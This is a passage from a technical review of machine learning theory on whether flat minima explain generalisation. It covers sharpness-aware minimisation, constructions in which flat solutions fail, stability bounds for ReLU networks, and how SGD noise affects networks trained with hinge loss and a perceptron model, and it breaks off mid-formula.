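For language models, the clearest benefit is less forgetting, which is a separate question from generalisation. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained models of 20 to 150 million weights with AdamW or SAM and then fine-tuned them. The SAM models had a similar or worse pretraining loss but forgot less when fine-tuned. In a 60-million-weight model fine-tuned on computer code, the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 with AdamW. In a model with a billion weights, a short final phase of SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% after the weights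 were rounded to 4 bits.

Fine-tuning causes less forgetting when the original loss curves less in the direction the weights move, because that loss then rises less. This is close to the definition of flatness. Higher learning rates and a shorter final phase of falling learning rates also reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretrained model worse.

This shows that flatness protects a model whose weights will change. The second link is about a model whose weights stay the same while the data change, and there the similar or worse pretraining loss is evidence against flatness helping. That loss also agrees with Vyas and colleagues' finding that training on fresh data leaves no generalisation gap for flatness to close.

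### Three outcomes on one task

Even if SAM's gains come from flatness, we can't tell from them whether flatness alone is enough for a model to generalise. Wen and colleagues tested this on a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two, so the other 28 are irrelevant. They used 100 training examples and squared-error loss, and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

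They used SAM with one example per batch because earlier theory shows that this version favours solutions with a small trace when the step size and radius are small. They compared four two-layer ReLU networks, which differ in how they normalise the hidden layer and in whether each hidden unit has a bias, a constant that sets the threshold at which the unit switches on.

| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest perfect fits generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
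|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Bias, no normalisation | No | No |
| Bias, simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

**Flatness can guarantee generalisation.** In a network without biases, every flattest perfect fit has a test loss of at most order d/P, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs and P the number of training examples. A unit without a bias switches on for x or for −x, so it is active on about half of all inputs and cannot single out one example. With batch normalisation, the guarantee needs a stricter condition on the training set, but SAM generalised well without it. The four largest hidden units learned almost exactly the sums and differences of the first two inputs. One had weights of 18.581 and −18.582 on them, and a total weight of 0.02 on the other 28.

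**The flattest solutions can fail on new data, and so does SAM.** With biases, a unit can switch on for a single training input, because the possible inputs are the corners of a 30-dimensional cube and a plane can always separate one corner from the rest. A network with one such unit per training example fits all 100 labels but outputs zero on every other input, so it fails on practically all of the roughly 1.07 billion possible inputs.

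It is still as flat as a perfect fit can be. Suppose only one unit is active on a given example, with activation a and outgoing weight v, so that va must equal the label, +1 or −1. The squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights is 31v² + a², where 31 is the squared length of the input, counting the bias as an extra input of 1. Its minimum is 2√31, or about 11.1, when a² = √31. The Hessian trace is twice the average squared gradient over the training examples, about 22.3, and no perfect fit has a lower one.

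A network with four units that respond to ±x₁ ± x₂ computes the correct rule and has the same trace of 22.3. The formula for the trace does not include the size of the incoming weights, so a unit's output can rise from zero to full height over an arbitrarily short distance without increasing the trace. Ma and Ying's argument that flat networks change slowly with their input applies only when the first-layer weights are small, and they are huge in the memorising network.

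A solution's flatness does not show whether it has learned the correct rule or only memorised the training data. SAM reached a flatter solution than full-batch gradient descent with weight decay, but it did much worse on new inputs and got worse still after 4,000 epochs. The same happened with a smooth version of the ReLU.

**The flattest solutions can fail, but SAM still generalises.** Layer normalisation divides the hidden layer's activations for each input by their overall length. In Wen and colleagues' simplified version, the memorising network and the correct one are again both as flat as possible. This time, SAM generalised almost perfectly, even when they limited the size of the first-layer weights to 10 so that SAM couldn't lower sharpness merely by increasing the weights.

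This result is the strongest evidence against flatness as an explanation of SAM's success. Because the good and bad solutions have the same sharpness, a preference for low sharpness cannot explain why SAM found the good one. Something else in the training dynamics, which Wen and colleagues do not identify, must have led SAM there. It must depend on the architecture, since without layer normalisation SAM found a solution that failed on new data.

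Flatness could still be part of the explanation. By favouring flat solutions, SAM might rule out many sharp ones that generalise badly, while another bias selects among the rest. Any success of SAM would then be evidence for the combination, not for flatness alone. The main experiments also use only one artificial rule and 100 training examples, though Wen and colleagues state that many of their results, including the experimental ones, extend to a broader family of data distributions.

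### Zero loss in a whole ball around the solution

A defender of flat minima could object that the Hessian trace only describes the loss very close to the solution. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) uses a much stronger definition, in which a solution is ρ-flat if the loss is exactly zero at every point within distance ρ of it. The paper considers only convex losses, which have no separate valleys. In this setting, ordinary gradient descent and SGD provably generalise as well as possible.

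Their construction treats each example as a long list of random bits, z₁, z₂, and so on, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. There are 2^P bits when the training set has P examples. The model has one weight for every bit and one extra weight u, and its loss on an example is

½ max(0, √(z₁w₁² + z₂w₂² + … + u²) − ρ)²

A weight affects the output only on examples where its bit is 1. With P = 10, there are 1,024 bits, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being 0 in all ten training examples. The chance that at least one bit is 0 in all ten is about 63%.

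Suppose bit 7 is always 0 in training, w₇ = 1, every other weight is zero, and ρ = 0.1. The training loss is zero and stays zero when the weights move by a distance of up to 0.1, because changes to w₇ don't affect it and the other weights stay too small to raise it. But half of all new examples have bit 7 equal to 1, and on these the loss is ½(0.9)², or 0.405. The average test loss is therefore about 0.2. It does not fall with more training data, as long as the number of bits grows too.

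Setting u = 0.1 and every other weight to zero gives zero loss on all possible examples, so this solution generalises perfectly, while the flat one fails on new data. But it is sharp, because it lies at the edge of the flat region, where increasing u by δ raises the loss to ½δ², the steepest rise that the assumptions allow.

The bad solution is flat because w₇ does not affect the loss on any training example. Flatness in a direction can mean that the model tolerates errors in the weights along that direction, or that the training data contain no information about it. Something similar could happen in a ReLU network, where a hidden unit that is inactive on every training example adds nothing to the sharpness, however large its outgoing weights are. The harm it does depends on how often new inputs activate it.

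In this example, setting all the weights to zero is also ρ-flat and generalises perfectly, so not every flat solution is bad. Schliserman and colleagues therefore asked whether algorithms that seek flatness would find the flat solutions that generalise.

They first analysed a version of SAM that uses the whole training set to find the true highest point of the loss within distance r. If r exceeds ρ by about 1/√N, where N is the number of steps, this algorithm converges to a flat minimum. But they construct a problem in which the test loss at that minimum stays above a fixed constant, however large the training set.

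For SAM itself, they construct a problem with ρ = 0 in which the test loss after N steps with learning rate η is at least of order

η²r²N

This happens because SAM normalises the gradient and always climbs the full distance r, so even a tiny slope can produce a real move. In the constructed problem, each step moves a different weight by about ηr in a harmful direction. Because these moves are at right angles, they add up to a displacement of about ηr√N after N steps, and the loss grows with the square of that displacement. With η = 1, r = 0.005 and N = 10,000, the displacement is about 0.5. The paper also gives an example where SAM converges to a sharp minimum although a ρ-flat one exists.

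Schliserman and colleagues also prove upper bounds. After P steps with a suitable learning rate, and with r close enough to ρ, the expected test loss is at most of order

β/P for gradient descent and SGD, and β/P + βr²P for SAM

where β is the highest curvature that the loss can have. With β = 1 and P = 10,000, the first term is 0.0001. A radius of 0.05, which Foret and colleagues recommended as a default, makes SAM's extra term 25, so the bound guarantees nothing. The radius would have to be about 0.0001 for the two terms to match.

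These are worst-case results for particular problems and settings. They don't imply that SAM usually does worse than SGD, and the lay summary of *Flat Minima and Generalization* states that they do not make flatness useless. The results also require the number of weights to grow exponentially with the size of the training set. With 100 examples, the first construction needs about 10³⁰ weights, far more than any real network has. Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether a smaller construction exists, and whether there are problems in which every flat solution fails.

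### What a limit on sharpness guarantees

Full-batch gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is at most 2/η. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied how well these stable minima generalise in two-layer ReLU networks as the input dimension d grows. The networks are of ordinary size and do not have to fit the training data exactly.

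Stability limits a weighted sum over the hidden units. For each unit, multiply the size of its incoming weights by the size of its outgoing weight, and then by a factor g. The sum of these products is at most

1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2L)

where R is the largest length of an input and L is the training loss. A small sum means a smooth function, so a limit on sharpness does restrict what the network can compute. But g is roughly the squared share of training inputs that activate the unit, times how far past the threshold those inputs lie on average. A unit that is active on 1% of the inputs therefore counts at most about 1/2,500 as much as one that is active on half of them, if they lie equally far past the threshold. A network can have very large weights and still be stable, provided that each unit is rarely active.

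Such units are easy to place in high dimensions. When the inputs are spread evenly through a ball, most lie near its surface, and the number of separate caps that fit on the surface grows exponentially with the dimension d. A unit can respond to one cap and ignore the rest. Liang and colleagues call the result neural shattering.

They prove that the generalisation gap of stable minima goes to zero as the number of training examples P grows, but in the worst case it shrinks no faster than P^(−2/(d+1)). Halving it then takes at least 8 times as much data when d = 5, about 1,000 times when d = 19, and about 10¹⁵ times when d = 99. For networks trained with weight decay, the corresponding gap shrinks at least as fast as about P^(−1/4), so 16 times as much data is enough to halve it in any dimension.

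Their experiments used noisy labels from a simple linear rule in 10 dimensions, with 512 training examples and 2,048 hidden units. Gradient descent with η = 0.9 reached the edge of stability, where the large steps kept sharpness near 2.2. Each unit was active on at most 10% of the examples, and the network fitted the noise, with an error of about 1.1 against a noise variance of 1. With η = 0.01 and weight decay to keep the weights small, the error was 0.055, about 20 times lower. The two runs differ in learning rate as well as weight decay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of flatness, but it shows that low sharpness did not prevent overfitting.

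### Whether real data escape the counterexamples

A defender of flatness can reply that real data are very different from these examples. Photographs have strong regularities that random corners of a cube and evenly spread points in a ball lack, and these regularities may prevent a flat network from memorising.

The best support for this reply comes from a paper in the same line of work. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) shows that what a limit on sharpness guarantees depends on how easily hidden units can isolate small groups of inputs. At one extreme, when all inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, flatness guarantees nothing, because a network with at most one hidden unit per example can fit any labels with a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/P, where D is the size of the largest label and P is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples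 and labels of ±1, this bound is 1.003, which is within the stability limit for any learning rate below about 1.99.

At the other extreme, suppose the inputs lie on a few flat m-dimensional pieces inside a much larger space. The gap then shrinks at least as fast as about P^(−1/(2m+4)), a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the larger space. In an experiment with 50-dimensional inputs and noisy labels, a network trained on points from a sphere fitted the noise, with an error of 1.02. The same kind of network trained on points from 20 lines had an error of 0.07. Liang and colleagues also compared MNIST images with random Gaussian inputs labelled by the same rule. Gradient descent quickly fitted the 30,000 Gaussian inputs exactly, but on the images it resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps.

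So the reply is partly right, since flatness is more useful when data have low-dimensional structure. But the guarantee is still weak, because for pieces with 10 dimensions, halving the bound takes 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as much data. Real networks do much better than that, so most of their success remains unexplained unless someone finds a tighter bound. The theory also covers only two-layer networks.

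Training can also reach flat minima that do badly on new data. Wen and colleagues' SAM runs and Liang and colleagues' gradient descent runs both did so from ordinary random weights, though on artificial data.

The reply also changes the claim, because if flatness works only for certain data and architectures, it is not sufficient for good generalisation. An explanation must also include whatever stops hidden units from memorising single examples. In Wen and colleagues' networks, removing the biases was enough to prevent memorisation. In the lines experiment, the data prevented it, and many units were active on 10% to 40% of the inputs, while most units in the network trained on the sphere were active on fewer than 10%. The number of examples each unit responds to depends on what the network has learned, and in these cases it distinguished good solutions from bad ones when low sharpness did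 not.

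## Hinge loss trained to zero, where every end point is flat

In the counterexamples above, theorists had to construct good and bad solutions that are equally flat. With hinge loss, every run that fits its training data ends at an equally flat solution, because the Hessian of the training loss is zero there. Sclocchi and colleagues used this fact in 2023 to argue against the static account. In their experiments SGD's noise still changed the test error, so it must act through something other than the curvature at the end point.

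### Why the curvature vanishes

An example has zero hinge loss once y f(x) reaches the margin κ. Suppose κ = 1 and the worst training example has y f(x) = 1.2. A small change to the weights might lower this to 1.15, but the loss would still be zero. Since the loss is zero at every nearby setting of the weights, its gradient and all its second derivatives are zero. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace are therefore zero, whether the network gets 5% or 40% of new examples wrong.

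Sclocchi and colleagues chose hinge loss because training stops by itself when the loss reaches exactly zero. Every run continues to that point, so they didn't have to decide how long to train, which was the subject of much of the dispute over batch size.

The one exception is training with infinitely small steps, which would stop at the edge of the zero-loss region, as soon as the last example reached the margin. Moving back from there would immediately raise the loss. Real steps overshoot the edge, so almost every run ends inside the region.

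The Hessian trace is also uninformative earlier in training. In a ReLU network without normalisation layers, the output is a piecewise linear function of any single weight when the others stay fixed, and hinge loss adds no curvature away from the margin. The diagonal of the Hessian, and therefore its trace, is zero throughout training except exactly at the kinks. The largest eigenvalue can be positive before the data are fitted, so a defender of flatness could still argue that curvature steers SGD during training, but the static account is about the minimum where training ends.

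Sclocchi and colleagues describe the static view as a bias towards broader minima of the *population* loss, the average loss over all possible examples. This loss is still above zero when training ends, because the network gets some new examples wrong, so its curvature can differ between end points. But explaining generalisation by this curvature would be nearly circular, because measuring it requires the same new data whose errors it is supposed to explain.

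### Lazy training and feature learning

The experiments vary the noise together with a second setting, the initialisation scale α. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, trained networks whose prediction is

α × [f(w, x) − f(w₀, x)]

where w₀ are the starting weights. The prediction starts at zero, and α determines how far the weights must move to fit the data. With a margin of 1 on the scaled output, an example has zero loss once the unscaled output has moved by at least 1/α in the right direction. Changing α is therefore equivalent to changing the margin to κ = 1/α.

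A network with two weights, a and b, and output abx shows the effect. Both weights start at 1, and the only training example is x = 1 with label +1.

- With α = 32,768, the output has to rise by only 0.00003, so each weight moves by about 0.000015. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights barely changes, and the network acts as a linear model with fixed features. This is the lazy regime.
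- With α = 1/1,024, the output has to rise by 1,024. Both weights grow to about 32, and so does each component of the gradient. In a larger network, growth of this kind also changes which inputs the hidden units respond to. This is the feature-learning regime.

The regime with the lower test error depends on the network. In the 2019 experiments, most of which used very small steps and so had no SGD noise, fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam did better when they learned features.

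Lowering α or adding enough SGD noise takes a network out of the lazy regime. The sparsity theorem of Pesme and colleagues shows that noise in their linear model acts like a smaller starting value, which suggests that lowering α and adding noise are interchangeable. Sclocchi and colleagues tested whether this holds in deep networks.

### Where noise helps and where it hurts

They trained two ReLU networks on 1,024 images each. A fully connected network with five hidden layers learned to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with batches of 16. A convolutional network with nine hidden layers learned to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from everything else, with batches of 64. For each network they varied α and the temperature T = η/B over a grid, kept the learning rate constant within a run, and trained until the hinge loss was zero.

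They varied T on the grid only by changing the learning rate, so step size and noise rose together. They checked separately, at α = 1, that test error, weight change and training time depend on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, not on either alone.

| Network and regime | What happens to test error as T rises |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, lazy | Slightly worse at first, then better, with the best result just before training diverges |
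| Convolutional, lazy, 1,024 images | Worse, all the way to the point where training diverges |
| Convolutional, lazy, more images | Worse at first, then better near that point |
| Both networks, feature learning | Best at a temperature proportional to the highest one that converges |

Both networks had their lowest test error on the grid in the feature-learning regime, at a well-chosen level of noise. The result for the fully connected network differs from the 2019 result without noise, where the lazy regime usually gave lower test error. The two studies used different images and training sets, so noise may explain only part of the difference.

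In the feature-learning regime, the highest usable temperature falls as α falls, and a short estimate gives the rate. In a network with D hidden layers, the output grows as the (D + 1)th power of the size w of the weights. It must reach 1/α, so w grows as α^(−1/(D+1)). The pull of the gradient grows as w^D and the effect of the noise as T w^(2D−1). The two balance when T is proportional to

α^((D−1)/(D+1))

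Above that temperature the noise overwhelms the gradient and training diverges. The exponent is 2/3 for five hidden layers, so cutting α by a factor of 8 cuts the highest usable temperature by a factor of 4. For nine hidden layers it is 4/5. Both exponents match the observed limits. In the lazy regime, neither the size of the weights nor the highest usable temperature depends much on α.

In the lazy convolutional network with 1,024 images, lowering α reduced the test error, whereas raising T increased it. More noise and a smaller initialisation therefore had opposite effects, so they are not always interchangeable. This result does not contradict the theorem of Pesme and colleagues, which covers a particular linear model with a sparse true rule.

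The same row of the table is hard to reconcile with the static account, which implies that test error should fall steadily as T rises. Sclocchi and colleagues also make this point, which does not depend on the Hessian being zero. A defender of the static account would have to show that flatness, by some measure that still works here, first falls and then rises as the noise increases.

### How the effects grow with noise and data

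The noise level that starts to matter depends on the number of training examples, P. To find out how, Sclocchi and colleagues recorded two quantities at the end of each run. The relative weight change Δw is the distance between the final and starting weights, divided by the length of the starting weights. The training time t* is the number of steps times the learning rate. Over a range of temperatures and training set sizes, the results followed power laws:

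Δw ∝ T^δ P^γ

t* ∝ T P^b

T_c ∝ P^(−a)

where T_c is the temperature at which the noise begins to affect the trained network. The table gives the exponents. The "small convolutional" network has three hidden layers, and the larger one is the network from the grid.

| Network and data | γ | δ | b | a, predicted from the weights | a, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lazy regime** | | | | | |
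| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.4 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.35 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| **Feature-learning regime** | | | | | |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
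| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each exponent has an error of about ±0.2. Sclocchi and colleagues chose the values that made the curves for different P overlap best, and estimated the error from how quickly the overlap got worse.

For the lazy fully connected network on MNIST, quadrupling the data increases the weight change by a factor of about 1.7 and the training time by a factor of about 6, and halves the temperature at which noise starts to matter. Doubling the temperature doubles both the weight change and the training time.

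The time t* is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η, so the number of steps is proportional to P^b/B and does not depend on η. Doubling η would roughly halve the number of steps if there were no noise, but with noise it does not reduce them, and in this sense noise delays the end of training. The number of passes over the data is proportional to P^(b−1), so on MNIST it rises by about half when P quadruples.

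In the lazy regime, noise should begin to matter when it changes the weights by about as much as their starting size, because the network then stops acting as a linear model. Setting Δw to a constant in the first law therefore predicts a = γ/δ. In the feature-learning regime, the weights have to grow even without noise, by an amount proportional to P^ζ. Noise matters once it changes the weights by more than this, which predicts a = (γ − ζ)/δ. For the fully connected network on MNIST, ζ is about 0.1, so the predicted a is (0.45 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.7.

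The agreement in the table is weaker than it looks, because with γ = 0.4 ± 0.2 and δ = 1 ± 0.2 the predicted a could lie anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.75. A second check is more convincing. When Sclocchi and colleagues plotted test error against weight change instead of temperature, the lazy networks began to improve at the same weight change for every training set size, though only approximately for the convolutional network. In the convolutional network's feature-learning regime, the shape of the error curve changed with P, so the threshold in that row comes from the weights alone.

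These laws apply only when batches are small enough for T to describe the noise. In later experiments with deep networks and hinge loss, Sclocchi and Wyart found that the batch size above which T fails to describe the noise also grows with the training set size P. On MNIST it grew as P^0.2 when the margin was very small and as P^0.4 when the margin was 1.

### The dynamical account

Sclocchi and colleagues explain the laws by how the network fits the last few training examples, which lie close to the true boundary between the classes. Noise makes the network respond to features of the input that are irrelevant to the task, and these responses can push such an example to the wrong side. To fit it, the network must respond more strongly to the relevant features, so the weights grow further and training takes longer. Adding data has a similar effect because it puts more examples close to the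 boundary. This would explain why P and T appear together in the laws. The growth can be calculated for a one-layer network, as the next section shows.

This account predicts that extra data should affect only the end of training. On MNIST, the fully connected network's training error followed the same curve at first for every P, and the curves separated only late in training.

The account so far explains the size of the weights but not the test error. According to Sclocchi and colleagues, noise strengthens both kinds of response but, unlike more data, does not bring the network's boundary closer to the true one. Noise affects performance most when the extra weight growth takes the network out of the lazy regime, so that its features can change.

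The growth alone does not determine whether that change is an improvement. Sclocchi and colleagues call the sign of the effect "a particularly vexing question", and they have no explanation for why the error of the lazy convolutional network first rises and then falls. The dynamical account gives the temperature at which noise matters, but not whether more noise will help. The static account predicts that more noise always helps, which is wrong for this network.

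Sclocchi and Wyart later measured how strongly the network's outputs agree with the labels on test images, and found that changes in this agreement coincide with changes in test error. They too conclude that a stronger response to the relevant features may or may not help, depending on the structure of the data. Despite their zero-Hessian argument, they do not rule out flatness in general, since they list a bias towards broader minima among the other effects SGD may have.

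### Whether the result carries over to cross-entropy

Engineers mostly train classifiers with cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero. Sclocchi and colleagues argue that their results also apply to cross-entropy if training stops early. In an appendix, they trained with cross-entropy until the training error was zero and the test error had stopped improving. They then took the saved weights with the lowest validation error, which came from slightly before the network had fitted every example. The weight change, training time and threshold temperature followed power laws with the same exponents as with hinge loss.

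This is good evidence that the growth of the weights does not depend on the exact loss. Geiger and colleagues had also reported essentially the same test performance with hinge loss and cross-entropy in leading architectures. But the comparison of power laws covers only the fully connected network on MNIST in the lazy regime.

The flatness argument does not carry over directly to cross-entropy. When cross-entropy training stops early, the loss is above zero and the Hessian is generally nonzero, so the end points can again be ranked by flatness. Matching exponents therefore show that the two losses produce similar dynamics, but not that curvature is irrelevant under cross-entropy.

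Sclocchi and Wyart also trained deep networks with hinge loss and a margin of 1, and compared the error at the end of training with the best earlier error. Early stopping made no difference for fully connected networks on MNIST, but for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 it removed most of the effect of learning rate and batch size on test error. In the convolutional networks, SGD's noise seems to act as a regulariser much like early stopping, and Sclocchi and Wyart conclude that something other than weight growth controls performance. This effect still comes from noise during training, but it differs from the one in the 2023 account.

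### Flatness at a finite distance

The zero-Hessian argument applies only to flatness measured infinitely close to the solution. Two end points with zero loss can still differ in how far the weights can move before the loss rises. Schliserman and colleagues used this distance to define a ρ-flat solution.

A model with one weight w and output wx, trained on x = 1 with label +1 and margin 1, has loss max(0, 1 − w). Starting from w = 0, gradient descent adds the learning rate η to the weight at each step until w is at least 1. With η = 0.3 it stops at w = 1.2, and with η = 0.7 at w = 1.4. The Hessian is zero at both points, but the weight can fall by 0.2 in the first case and by 0.4 in the second before the loss rises. Worst-case sharpness with a radius of 0.3 is 0.1 at the first point and zero at the second.

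So flatness can rank end points after all, and here the larger step size leads to the flatter one. But both weights classify every input the same way. Multiplying the weight by ten after training, from 1.4 to 14, increases the zero-loss radius from 0.4 to 13 without changing any classification. This resembles the layer rescaling of Dinh and colleagues, except that it makes the solution flatter instead of sharper. It also increases the outputs, which can affect the loss but not the predicted class.

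Dividing the radius by the length of the weights does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a linear model has two training examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label +1 and margin 1.

| Weights | Zero-loss radius | Radius ÷ length of weights | Distance to first training mistake ÷ length of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| (6, 2) | 1 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| (30, 10) | 9 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

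The last two rows describe the same classifier at different scales. By relative radius, it is sharper than the first classifier at one scale and flatter at the other. Only the last column gives a consistent ranking, because it ignores the margin κ and measures how far the weights must move, relative to their length, before the model misclassifies a training example.

A defender of flatness therefore has a workable measure, but in a linear model it depends only on where the decision boundary lies relative to the training examples. When all inputs have the same length, it is the quantity that support vector machines maximise. An explanation based on this measure would depend on how far the examples lie from the boundary, and the shape of the loss would add nothing.

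Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, analysed a one-layer network whose N weights are all +1 or −1, so they cannot be scaled up. The inputs are also ±1, and the output is their weighted sum divided by √N. Flipping one weight changes the sum by 2, so a solution that clears a margin κ on every example still classifies them all correctly after any set of fewer than κ√N/2 flips. With 10,000 weights and κ = 0.4, that is any set of up to 19 flips.

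That is a worst-case guarantee, and typical flips do far less damage because their effects partly cancel. Baldassi and colleagues calculated that nearly all weight settings within a small distance of a typical solution with a positive margin are also solutions, even when that distance is a fixed fraction of the weights. Typical solutions with no margin are isolated. Solutions with large margins are much rarer, but they lie close together in dense regions. In this model, large margins and flatness over a finite radius occur together.

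The model gives no direct information about test error, because the training labels are random. Its relevance to generalisation depends on earlier calculations by the same school, which found that dense regions of solutions generalise close to optimally.

Local entropy is the logarithm of the number of solutions within a given distance. Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima*, used it as a training objective and reported flatter minima and lower test error for common image networks. To measure flatness, they recommend local energy, a related quantity that is easier to compute, and cite extensive tests in which it was the best predictor of generalisation. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, present local entropy as the answer to the rescaling problem. It works well when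 the length of the weights is fixed. When the weights can grow freely, as in Sclocchi and colleagues' networks, local entropy again depends on the scale of the weights.

Sclocchi and colleagues measured test error, weight change and training time, but no finite-radius sharpness, so their results rule out the Hessian at the end point as the explanation but leave the finite-radius version untested. The raw radius would probably grow with the noise, because larger steps overshoot further and the weights grow more, but it could do so without any change in predictions. A more informative test would measure the relative distance to the first training mistake across the grid of α and T. To explain the test error in the lazy convolutional network with many images, this distance would have to shrink and then grow as the noise increases, because the error first rises and then falls.

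### Later work on noise during training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also argue that noise has its effect during training, but they describe that effect differently. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, they argue that noise keeps the network moving between valleys for longer, and that this leads to flatter minima.

Yang and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST with cross-entropy loss and saved its weights at many points during training. From each save they continued with full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise and so settles in whatever valley the network has reached. Continuations from later saves ended in flatter places with lower test loss. Those from saves after a certain time all made nearly the same mistakes on test images. They call this time the freezing time, because SGD no longer moves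 between valleys after it.

They then repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each combination. The freezing time, again counted as steps times learning rate, and the final flatness both rose with the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

Their model of two equally deep valleys explains why. In a fixed landscape, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley because it makes escape easier from both. But as training proceeds, the barrier between the valleys rises and the preference for the flatter one strengthens. A noisier run settles in one valley later, when the preference is stronger, and this outweighs the weakening caused by the noise.

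The evidence that this improves generalisation is weak. Test accuracy varied little, and the gain that Yang and colleagues report is in the best of the 20 runs, a figure that would rise with a wider spread between runs even if the average stayed the same. They measure flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues, and acknowledge that layer rescaling accounts for part of its growth during the noise-free continuations. They do not discuss hinge loss trained to zero, where all ten eigenvalues would be zero and the measure would be infinite at every end point.

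The two accounts also differ on timing. In most of Yang and colleagues' settings, the valley where training would end was already determined by the time the network classified every training image correctly. Sclocchi and colleagues place the main effect at the end of training, when the network fits the last and hardest examples. Both could be right, since Yang and colleagues used cross-entropy and a standard network, while much of Sclocchi and colleagues' study concerned the lazy regime.

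Other studies suggest that delay need not change the outcome. In deep linear networks, according to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, SGD's noise mainly changes how long each stage of learning takes, not the order in which the network learns the parts of the task. Without label noise, SGD also ends at the same solution as noise-free training. Longer training therefore does not by itself explain a change in test error, and the dynamical account also needs the change of features that nonlinear networks allow. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) maps training over temperature and the variance of the starting weights, much as the 2023 grid does, and finds a region where a large starting variance stalls training from the start. It uses squared loss, so it does not test the argument about zero curvature.

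An experiment could compare the two accounts without measuring curvature. Yang and colleagues' freezing time depends only on which test images the networks get wrong. *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) similarly measures noise at zero training error by the distance between two runs that share a starting point but draw different batches. Either method would work for hinge loss. If noise mainly selects a valley early, noise-free continuations of a hinge-loss run should make nearly the same test mistakes well before the loss reaches zero. If noise acts through the last examples, the mistakes should keep changing until the end.

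## What the noise does in a perceptron trained with hinge loss

According to the dynamical account, SGD's noise makes a network's weights grow more before the network can fit its last few training examples. This is hard to check in a deep network because nobody can cleanly separate the weights that respond to relevant features from the rest. The separation is easy in a perceptron, a one-layer network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Sclocchi and colleagues tested the idea in a perceptron in 2023, and Sclocchi and Wyart later worked out how its weights change during training. In this model, noise enlarges the weights and prolongs training but doesn't improve the test error.

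### The model

Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is the sign of the first one, x₁. The other d − 1 numbers are random and don't affect the label. The perceptron's output is w·x/√d, where the weights w start at zero. SGD trains it with hinge loss of margin κ until the loss is exactly zero. The calculation assumes that d is large and that P, the number of training examples, is much larger than d.

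The weights have a useful part, w₁, which multiplies x₁, and a useless part, w⊥, which multiplies the other inputs. A perfect classifier has a positive w₁ and w⊥ = 0. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any classification, so the test error depends only on the ratio of w₁ to the length ‖w⊥‖.

The task is harder when more examples lie near the boundary x₁ = 0. The model gives x₁ a density proportional to |x₁|^χ exp(−x₁²/2), so the share of examples within a small distance ε of the boundary is proportional to ε^(1+χ). Halving the distance halves this share when χ = 0 and divides it by about 5.7 when χ = 1.5. A larger χ therefore makes the task easier.

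Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022) studied this density in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, using a method that fits data with fixed features. According to Sclocchi and Wyart, the paper's estimates of χ are about 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 6 for MNIST.

### Noise sets the size of the useless weights

When SGD draws an example whose loss is above zero, it adds (η/B) y x/√d to the weights, where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. The addition to w₁ is always positive, because y x₁ = |x₁|. The addition to w⊥ points in a nearly random direction, and a long series of these additions makes w⊥ longer, just as a random walk moves away from its starting point.

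Something also pulls w⊥ back. The examples that the perceptron has not yet fitted tend to be those for which w⊥ pushes the output the wrong way, so correcting them shortens w⊥. With T = η/B and n for the fraction of examples not yet fitted, the length of w⊥ changes at the rate

n × [T/(2‖w⊥‖) − a/√d]

where a depends only on χ. The bracket is zero when ‖w⊥‖ = T√d/(2a), which for χ = 1.5 is about 0.29 T√d. The factor n affects how quickly w⊥ reaches this length but not the length itself. With T = 2 and d = 100, it is about 5.7.

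### The useful weight must outgrow the noise

The perceptron fits an example once

w₁|x₁| ≥ κ√d + c‖w⊥‖

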